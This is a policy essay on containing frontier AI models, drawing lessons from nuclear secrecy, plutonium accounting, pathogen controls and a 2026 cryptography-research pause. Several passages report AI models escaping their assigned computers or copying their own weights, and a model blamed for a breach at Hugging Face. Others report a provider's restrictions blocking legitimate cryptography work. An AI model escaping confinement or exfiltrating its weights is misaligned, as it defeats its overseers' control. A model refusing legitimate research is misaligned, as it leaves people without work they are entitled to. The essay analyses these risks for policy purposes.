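# Frontier AI containment as a national security priority: what nuclear and biosecurity controls teach

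## What containment means and what national security status adds

Frontier AI containment means restricting the most capable AI systems to authorised people, places and uses. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, so older models lose the label as newer ones surpass them. Private companies build nearly all of these models, and in the United States they still make most decisions about securing and releasing them.

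Governments put nuclear weapons technology and dangerous pathogens under secrecy rules, material accounting, armed guards, staff vetting, licences, export controls and inspections. Officials and researchers now ask which of those controls would work on AI, and what they would cost.

Containment depends largely on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes enormous computing power, but they are stored as computer files, which are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, whereas stolen uranium is missing from the inventory. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are usually called open-weight models.

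### Custody, confinement and access restriction

Containment has three parts, and they can fail separately.

Custody means preventing theft or unauthorised copying of model weights. Someone who copies the weights can use them indefinitely, even though the company still has the original. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a policy memo on frontier AI and national security, argue that most frontier companies' present security leaves them vulnerable to capable state and criminal attackers. They want government and industry to develop standards for high-security data centres and to test the cost on a small scale first.

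Confinement means preventing a running model from acting outside the computers and permissions that its operators have assigned to it. It mattered little when models only answered questions, but it is important for models that work as agents, which run programs, log in to accounts and work for hours without a person watching each step.

Access restriction means limiting who may use a model's dangerous capabilities, even when the weights never leave the developer. Through Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic limits access to its Mythos model. Rosen and Covino think such limits give defenders a head start only if agencies share what the defenders find, so that others can patch the same weaknesses in time.

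Access restriction and confinement both depend on custody. Someone who steals the weights can run the model with no customer checks and can probably train away its refusals. A developer who publishes weights deliberately gives up custody, and with it the ability to restrict access. A confinement failure can also become a custody failure if a model that gets out of its assigned computers can reach its own weights and copy them elsewhere.

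These parts of containment apply unevenly to nuclear material and pathogens. Uranium does not leave a building unless somebody carries it out, so nuclear security mostly involves keeping custody of material and deciding who may handle it. Pathogens can also escape by accident, on a glove or in a researcher's lungs, so laboratories distinguish biosafety, which prevents accidental exposure or release, from biosecurity, which prevents theft and deliberate misuse. Biology is therefore the closer precedent for confinement, although a capable AI agent pursuing a task might look for a way out, which a pathogen does not do.

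These questions became pressing in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that it considered the cyber capabilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release, and Rosen and Covino noted reports of similar abilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic took two newer models offline to comply with a government export directive, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). In July, OpenAI attributed a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to one of its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute. Richards and Arrington (2026) write in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that people now see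 advanced AI less as commercial software than as "strategic national assets".

### What changes when security agencies take charge

A national security control is a legal restriction that a government justifies by threats to the state, usually with more secrecy and executive discretion than ordinary safety regulation allows. The case for putting AI under such controls predates the events of 2026. An essay in the defence and strategy magazine War on the Rocks (2025) compared advanced AI laboratories to "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" and contrasted them with pharmaceutical firms, where disclosure and product safety are the main goals. It argued that transparency rules do nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing or sabotaging a model.

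The way the United States regulates an ordinary hazard, such as a dangerous space heater, provides a baseline for seeing what national security status changes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a civilian agency, can begin making a rule by publishing a notice. Under section 2058 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the notice must name the product and the risk of injury and summarise the regulatory alternatives. Consumers and affected companies can challenge the finished rule in court. Under a neighbouring provision, judges may uphold it only if "substantial evidence on the record taken as a whole" supports the Commission's key findings. They can also make the government pay the challenger's legal costs.

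President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, makes that determination after consulting other officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

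Developers see the test results only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, concludes that developers have limited ability to contest the label because the record is classified and the standard is undefined. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that a White House official said agencies had finished the review framework by its August 1 deadline, but the government had not published the text.

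There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A public notice describing exactly how a model breaks into a power company's network would help attackers, and a rulemaking that takes a year is little use against a newly discovered weakness. The order brings in the secrecy and discretion of a national security control, but it does not compel developers to take part. Those who volunteer give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners, and the president expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence for new models.

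To compel companies, the executive branch has to use other powers, and export control law is the most readily available. Congress has exempted export controls from many of the usual checks. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, already excuses agencies from public-notice rulemaking where "a military or foreign affairs function" is involved. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code goes further by exempting export controls from the Act's rulemaking and judicial review sections, with two exceptions that concern penalties. A company can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond what Congress authorised. But it can't bring the claim that a heater manufacturer would normally bring, that a decision was arbitrary or badly supported.

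Congress has limited control over the export regulations. The president must notify one Senate committee and one House committee before amending them and must explain the reasons. The Commerce Department must also report to Congress every year, including on how the controls affect American scientific and technological leadership. These duties keep Congress informed, but it would have to pass a law to stop a change.

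National security status also gives the state reasons to demand access for itself. Three days after the June order, the administration issued a memorandum on AI and national security. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the memorandum directs the security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify one without federal approval. A government that regards a model as a strategic asset may want to keep it from others and guarantee its own access, and the second aim has little to do with safety.

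Congress decides how much secrecy and discretion a national security control allows, whatever its subject, and it can attach conditions. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an emergency power over frontier models that would require written determinations, strict time limits, proportionate remedies and court review. This would still be a national security control, but it would have much of the procedure of product-safety law.

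### How the two older regimes grew

The nuclear and biological controls accumulated over more than half a century, through national laws and international agreements:

- **1946:** The US Atomic Energy Act gave a new civilian commission control of nuclear materials and facilities, and made nuclear weapons information secret by law.
- **1954:** A second Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and run reactors under government licence, and opened the way to cooperation with other countries.
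- **1957:** Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons.
- **1968:** The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature; states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection, while the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.
- **1972:** The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but creating no inspectorate.
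- **1996:** Congress ordered rules on the transfer of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that could cause severe harm, after a man with no legitimate need had obtained plague bacteria by mail order.
- **2001–2002:** After letters containing anthrax killed five people, Congress extended the select agent rules from transfer to possession and use, and required background checks.

The government owned nuclear technology first and let companies in eight years later, on its own terms. Biological research was already spread across universities, hospitals and companies when controls arrived, and the American rules had to fit around work that nobody wanted to stop. Frontier AI resembles biology in this respect, since companies built the technology and sold it widely before the state took a close interest. The 1946 Act also shows that security status need not mean military control, because Congress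 debated the issue and put the bomb programme under civilians.

### What a precedent can be used for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the most systematic reply to the frequent objection that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. It reviews 43 English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, which Hatz found by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then following up reference lists. Each work focuses on AI risk or governance and draws explicitly on the nuclear domain for lessons. Hatz excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

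Papers that compare AI with nuclear weapons acknowledge the differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is software, which is hard to detect and count. It also changes faster, and private industry leads its development. No event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its danger.

Hatz's central finding is that authors use the nuclear precedent in several ways, and that only direct copying demands a close resemblance.

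The nuclear comparison is useful partly because AI researchers can borrow and adapt Cold War strategists' ideas about deterrence and stability. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. The borrowed terms also help researchers state exactly how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

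The nuclear precedents also include failures. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. Several authors conclude that an AI agreement with the same flaw would fail too. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's wartime secrecy, and infers that even an AI project guarded as tightly as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, leaving rivals close behind and little time for safety work.

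A third use is to widen the range of policies that people will discuss seriously. Between 1944 and 1951, statesmen and scientists considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. Their attempt failed, but it makes a comparably ambitious proposal for AI harder to dismiss.

Hatz is right that these uses of the analogy still work despite large differences between AI and nuclear technology, though warnings seem to need more similarity than the other two. Ord's inference, for example, holds only if AI secrets leak in roughly the way bomb secrets did. But the warning that IAEA-style inspection would struggle with software depends on how AI differs from nuclear technology. The review's selection rules would have excluded a work that rejected the analogy in a few pages without examining a nuclear case, so the 43 studies come mostly from people who already found the comparison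 worth making. They can show how researchers use the precedent, but not that its lessons are correct. The review also does not cover biosecurity.

Differences between AI and nuclear or biological technology matter most when a control is copied outright. Inspectors can account for uranium because it is a physical material that they can weigh and measure. A similar system for AI would have to track something as hard to hide and as necessary to the result. Several proposals in Hatz's review would use advanced chips, which are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues, who develop that idea at length, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that once a developer releases trained weights, controls on hardware may no longer contain the model.

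## Secrecy: classifying dangerous knowledge

Secrecy is older than nearly all the other nuclear controls. American officials kept bomb research secret during the Second World War, hoping that a country without the knowledge could not build a bomb, and Congress kept the secrecy system after the war. For AI, the relevant knowledge is how companies train frontier models, what weaknesses those models find in software and mathematics, and what dangerous abilities appear in testing. Model weights are also information, but someone who steals them gets a finished model without learning how to make one, so protecting weights mostly means guarding computers.

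### How Restricted Data works

The 1946 Atomic Energy Act called the information it protected Restricted Data, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system. The 1954 Act redefined the category in terms that still apply. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry defines it as information on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when officials remove it.

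The definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on certain subjects, regardless of who produced it or how. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home, without government money or secret documents, has therefore produced Restricted Data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 2001 the Energy Department used this rule to classify parts of a laser process for enriching uranium that the Australian firm Silex had developed privately. According to the encyclopedia article *Born secret*, the department has acknowledged that the doctrine caused a "great deal of controversy".

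Anyone who wants access to Restricted Data needs a clearance and a work-related reason. The 1954 Act requires investigators to look into the person's character, associations and loyalty first. Weapons designers hold the Energy Department's Q clearance. Restricted Data is a category, not a level of secrecy, so each document in it is also marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much harm its release could do.

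The Energy Department can declassify Restricted Data only if it decides that publication would not create an undue risk to national defence. If the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree. The two departments can also move such information into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name, but which the armed forces can handle much like their other secrets. Restricted Data never becomes public automatically, however old it is.

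Someone who discloses Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if they only had reason to believe the disclosure would have that effect. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens, though American law very rarely allows such orders against publishers.

Two other American systems of secrecy work differently:

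| | Restricted Data | Ordinary classification | Patent secrecy order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Executive Order 13526 of 2009 | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 |
| What makes the information secret | Its subject | An official's decision that disclosure could damage national security | A defence agency's objection to a patent application |
| Private work | Covered | Covered only if the government owns or controls the information | Covered |
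| Duration | Until officials declassify it | Usually 10 to 25 years, with exceptions | One year in peacetime, renewable |

Ordinary classification would not cover most frontier AI research. A company that invents a training method with its own money owns the result, and officials cannot classify it unless the company did the work for the government or gave the government control of it.

The Invention Secrecy Act applies to private inventors. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency objects, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years, while one who complies can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for an encryption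 device, and the government withdrew it within months after an outcry. The Act would catch few AI training methods, because it only affects people who apply for patents, and an AI company can keep a method as a trade secret instead.

Congress could close these gaps with an AI version of Restricted Data, but it would struggle to write the definition. Few people outside government and its contractors need to know how to shape a plutonium core, but a definition such as "all data concerning the training of frontier models" would cover a good deal of statistics, chip engineering and everyday programming, much of it in textbooks. The frontier also moves, so a method restricted one year might be taught in ordinary courses the next. A narrower law could cover specific dangerous results, such as an AI-generated weapon design, but it would not restrict the training methods.

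### How nuclear secrets got out

The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to organise secrecy before any government did. In early 1939 he asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and that spring published measurements suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. American journals began holding back fission papers the following year. According to a study by Grace, which Hatz summarises, Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at best, though his campaign probably helped prepare the ground for later censorship. The secrecy also drew attention in the Soviet Union, where the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

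Soviet intelligence already had a much better source in Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to Moscow. He went to the United States with a British team in 1943 and reached Los Alamos the next year. The Americans relied on British assurances about his loyalty. In 1945 Fuchs gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and at least two other people at Los Alamos were also passing information. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Fuchs confessed in January 1950.

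Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb program a year or two. It didn't save more because the Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, however good their stolen designs were. But a rival that already has enough advanced chips could try a stolen AI training method within weeks.

Toby Ord's inference that AI secrets would leak in the same way is an objection to one plan, in which researchers leave most safety work until just before they build very powerful AI. AI companies may keep secrets even less well than Los Alamos, whose staff lived behind a fence in wartime, because AI researchers often change employers and take what they know with them. But Fuchs handed over a nearly complete design, while an AI researcher who remembers the main idea of a training method may not remember the hundreds of small engineering choices that make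 it work.

Secrecy can also fail without a spy. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from unclassified publications, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The Energy Department declared that parts of the article were Restricted Data, and the government sued.

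In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren barred publication of the article in March. Warren accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a huge industrial effort, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He thought delaying publication would do less harm than contributing even slightly to nuclear war.

The order lasted about six months. In the meantime, a researcher found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, because the government had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, described the design in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed the letter on September 16. The government dropped the case the next day. No appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to silence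 a private author in this way. *Restricted Data*, another encyclopedia article, calls the case the only court test of this power.

By suing, the government also revealed that Morland's account was roughly right, since it was unlikely to go to court over a bad guess. An agency that tried to suppress a paper on AI training methods would have the same problem. AI companies test many ideas that do not work, so an official objection would show competitors which idea to try next.

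### Biology and the bird flu papers

American biologists work under nearly the opposite default. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985 amid worries that the Soviet Union was exploiting American science, covers federally funded fundamental research in every field. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. If such research needs control for security reasons, officials should classify it. Researchers may conduct and publish unclassified work freely unless a statute restricts it.

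The directive spares universities a vague middle category of research that is unclassified but that they must not discuss. In 2011 two teams produced results that many people wanted to put in that category. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam had altered an H5N1 bird flu virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison did something similar with a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic virus. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects.

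In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never made such a request before, and its recommendation was not binding. In January leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured eventually publishing the papers in full.

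The board changed its mind in late March, voting unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. The new drafts explained the risks better, and Fouchier's made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Members also heard more about how the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains in birds. Nobody had found a workable way to send the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Officials would have had to choose recipients in many countries, and export and freedom-of-information laws complicated the task. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

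The board saw the manuscripts only after the viruses existed and Fouchier had described the work at a conference, so its first recommendation came very late. Later American policy therefore focuses more on funding decisions made before an experiment starts. The extra information did not settle the argument, since six members still voted against Fouchier's paper. No one is publicly known to have misused either paper, but few groups have the skill to do so, so the absence of known misuse is only weak evidence that the majority was right.

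In AI, Directive 189 protects researchers who are some distance from the frontier. It covers a university group with a federal grant, but not Anthropic or OpenAI, which fund their own research and keep much of it proprietary.

### Cryptography: from voluntary review to the 2026 pause

Cryptography is the closest software precedent. An encryption method is mathematics that anyone can copy and run. Governments want to protect their own codes and break other people's.

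University researchers began publishing strong new encryption methods in the 1970s, and the NSA worried about losing its near-monopoly. At the agency's urging, the American Council on Education convened a study group, which proposed in 1981, as a compromise, that researchers send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could suggest changes, and authors could refuse them. Davida, the inventor who had received the secrecy order, sat on the group and dissented.

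Some researchers took part, and the NSA objected to only a few papers. The arrangement depended on goodwill and could not stop a determined outsider. In 1989, after hearing from the NSA, Xerox decided not to publish a paper on encryption by its employee Ralph Merkle. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

The government could also restrict publication by law, because it treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. In the early 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. United States* a federal trial judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals court panel agreed in 1999, by two votes to one, chiefly because the scheme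 gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines for their decisions and gave applicants no proper route to a judge. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. The panel's opinion is therefore influential but not binding, and a more tightly drafted licensing law with deadlines and court review might survive a similar challenge.

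In July 2026 AI companies were still publishing what their models found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been privately telling officials of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had done so at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November,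 according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive research, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users could do.

The public learned of this only in December. On December 2 the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement, which did not mention a pause, saying that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exact timelines.

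On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping the companies resist foreign spies (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The NSA's denial is hard to reconcile with the reports, unless the agency thinks that halting one line of research doesn't count as slowing technology.

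Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Cryptography has no equivalent of the Restricted Data statute, so the arrangement so far resembles the voluntary review of the 1980s. It is probably more effective, because the NSA can now talk to three companies instead of having to persuade academics at many universities. It also takes effect earlier, since a pause prevents research that the NSA would previously have seen only as a finished paper.

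The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects to this change. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, and closer work with security agencies. It opposes slowing discovery because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. If adversaries find a weakness anyway, the pause will only have delayed the defenders. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI cites the same argument with approval.

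The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. Labs that pause produce no new findings to leak. Security clearances don't remove that risk, since Fuchs had one and was still disloyal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the government was right to make the decisions here because its interest in encryption is so strong, though he called encryption "a little bit of special case".

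Whether theft or independent discovery is the bigger worry depends on how far behind the rivals are. One source in Geo News said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That figure describes models in general, and a Chinese lab might need longer to find these particular weaknesses, or might have found them already. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, and slower organisations will surely take longer. If 90 days is roughly right, rivals will find the weaknesses before the repairs are complete, and a pause does not speed up the repairs. A pause would make more sense if the labs' security were so poor that spies could steal a finding as soon as it existed.

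The restrictions have also spread from the companies' own research to their customers. In early December Anthropic barred users from developing new ways to break widely used cryptography, according to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs 2026). The company expected the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but conceded that it might block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography. Hardly any users are cryptographers, so that percentage is a poor measure of the effect on those who are. Grubbs, a cryptographer, has heard from colleagues whose ordinary research requests the models now refuse. He fears that the NSA could suppress independent cryptography without passing a law or censoring a paper, because researchers would lose the tool they need. It is too early to know whether the damage will be that large, but the Bernstein litigation offers little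 help against it, because a company that refuses to answer a customer is not a government licensing speech, unless someone can prove that the government forced the company to refuse.

### Which AI knowledge could stay secret

Training methods are the hardest to protect for long. Companies already have a strong commercial motive to keep them as trade secrets, and competitors still catch up. Government classification could add prison sentences and vetting, which might slow deliberate leaks, but it would not stop a rival from having the same idea independently. It could realistically delay rivals by months, and only for methods that few people know and that competitors cannot guess from the finished model.

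Newly discovered vulnerabilities are better suited to secrecy, because the need for it ends when defenders have repaired the weakness. Repairing a flaw in a web browser can take days. Cryptography is much harder to repair, because millions of systems must change, and someone who recorded encrypted messages years ago can still read them once the method is broken. The most useful information may already be public, however. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods but confirmed that weaknesses exist, and Grubbs notes a newspaper report naming elliptic-curve cryptography, a common family of methods, as an area of concern. Other researchers now know roughly where to look. The government could not have avoided some disclosure, because it had to give people a reason to replace their encryption.

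Whether test results should be secret depends on how detailed they are. Officials could publish the finding that a model can break into a certain kind of network and withhold the transcript of the break-in. They also have good reason to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on them and make the results meaningless. Results lose value as newer models replace the one tested, so there is little case for keeping them secret for decades.

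Secrecy makes errors harder to find. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a classified design that let officials with legal authority unlock conversations. A small group of outside experts with special access reviewed the secret algorithm and found nothing wrong. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, experimented with the device and found a flaw outside the algorithm they had reviewed. The check on the unlocking feature was only 16 bits long, so users could defeat the feature by having a computer try many values until it forged a valid check.

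AI-generated findings may need this sort of scrutiny even more. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the Cryptography Engineering blog, explains that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. A subtler result, such as a modest speed-up against AES, is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but human experts often have to confirm that the theorem means what everyone thinks it means. If only a few people with clearances can review a result, they may miss a mistake, and the government could spend heavily on replacing sound encryption or trust a repair that doesn't work.

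Events in late 2026 allow a rough comparison between publishing dangerous findings and withholding them. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods, and independent cryptographers could read it and say it was impractical, as *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts. They could not check the weaknesses the companies withheld. Rumours spread that AI was about to break encryption altogether, even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat, and the price of bitcoin plunged. The withheld findings may well have been more dangerous, so publishing them in full could have been worse. But keeping the details secret meant that officials and companies had to ask the public to take their reassurance on trust.

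Secrecy also affects decisions inside government. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study of early nuclear diplomacy Hatz reviews, argue that it can badly damage how an organisation deliberates and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. Officials who cannot consult outside experts are more likely to act on mistaken beliefs, and secrecy can also hide their abuses.

The most useful feature for AI in the older American secrecy systems is the expiry date on patent secrecy orders. In peacetime, an order lapses after a year unless an agency decides again that the invention must stay secret. AI findings would need a much shorter period, perhaps 90 days for an ordinary software flaw and longer for cryptography, with outside experts cleared to check the result in the meantime. Restricted Data, by contrast, stays secret until an official releases it, and AI knowledge goes out of date too quickly for that.

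## Counting dangerous materials: uranium, pathogens, chips and weights

Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union had to make its own plutonium before it could test a bomb. Anyone else with a good design would also need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are hard to produce, so governments try to track the entire supply. Several proposals would control AI similarly, by tracking the chips used to train it.

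### Accounting for plutonium

A nuclear plant's accounts resemble a shop's stocktaking. The operator measures everything that enters or leaves an area, and about once a year measures what is there. The IAEA, whose inspectors check the figures, calls any gap "material unaccounted for":

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Receipts include plutonium produced on site, and shipments include measured waste. If an area starts the year with 500 kg, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, it should end with 520 kg. If the operator finds only 515 kg, 5 kg are unaccounted for.

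The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Losses also need to be detected quickly, because the agency estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), the usual goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks large plants cannot meet this goal.

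A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, cannot account for its material exactly because it handles liquids and powders that it can only measure approximately. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when such a plant balances its plutonium accounts. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This figure is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that measurement alone produces.

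An inspector has to decide how large a gap should raise the alarm. To keep false alarms to 5%, the threshold must be 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors, for a total of 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. If a thief took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

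Lyman cites a similar calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT, who estimated in 1990 that the smallest detectable loss at Japan's planned Rokkasho plant would be 246 kg. According to PNNL, a US government laboratory, American engineers had run into the problem by the late 1970s, when the size of the Barnwell plant made the IAEA's detection goals hard to meet.

Better instruments only partly solve this. With an uncertainty of 0.3%, the 8-tonne plant could still lose 79 kg before detection became reliable. Taking inventory every month would help more, because less plutonium passes through between counts. By the same formula, the detectable loss would fall to about 22 kg, provided the operator could measure the plutonium inside pipes and tanks equally well without stopping the plant, but a thief could still avoid reliable detection by taking a smaller amount each month.

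Gaps between recorded and measured material have led to long disputes. By 1994, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai-mura, Japan. Much of it was powder stuck inside the gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets for handling plutonium, but the instrument that measured the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the gap public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. By late 1996, the gap was below 10 kg.

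A pipe at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, leaked for about nine months before anyone confirmed it in 2005. The escaped solution contained about 190 kg of plutonium. The accounting staff noticed the loss before the safety instruments detected it, but that took eight months. The company had earlier described its accounts as nearly real-time. The leak was an accident, and a theft might have been harder to catch because a thief would have had a reason to falsify the records.

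Inspectors compensate by turning as much material as possible into items they can count. Once plutonium powder is in a numbered can with an intact seal, they rarely need to measure it again. Some seals use a loop of optical fibre and log every opening, and cameras record the store when no inspector is there. In an area that holds only such items, the IAEA expects the unaccounted-for amount to be zero and investigates any other result.

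In *Data*, a commentary on Japan's 2004 plutonium accounts, the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC objects that small yearly gaps can add up to a significant quantity. The Japanese government replies that seals and surveillance supplement the accounting. They do, but they are least useful for plutonium moving through the pipes, which is also the hardest to measure.

### Vials, customers and DNA orders

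Weighing pathogens would be nearly useless for detecting theft, because a thief needs only a trace and can leave the vial in the freezer. A bacterium that divides once an hour can have a billion descendants after 30 hours.

American select agent rules therefore require laboratories to count containers and record who handles them. A laboratory must register with the government. For each agent in long-term storage, it must record where the agent came from, how many vials it has, where it keeps them, and who took one out and when. Toxins cannot reproduce, so the rules for them are based on quantity. A laboratory with no more than 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, for example, is exempt from registration.

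Even counts of vials can be wrong. In 2009 the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, found more than 9,000 vials in its freezers that were not listed in its database. In 2014 workers clearing a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. A surplus is a security problem as well as a shortage, because nobody will notice if an unrecorded vial disappears.

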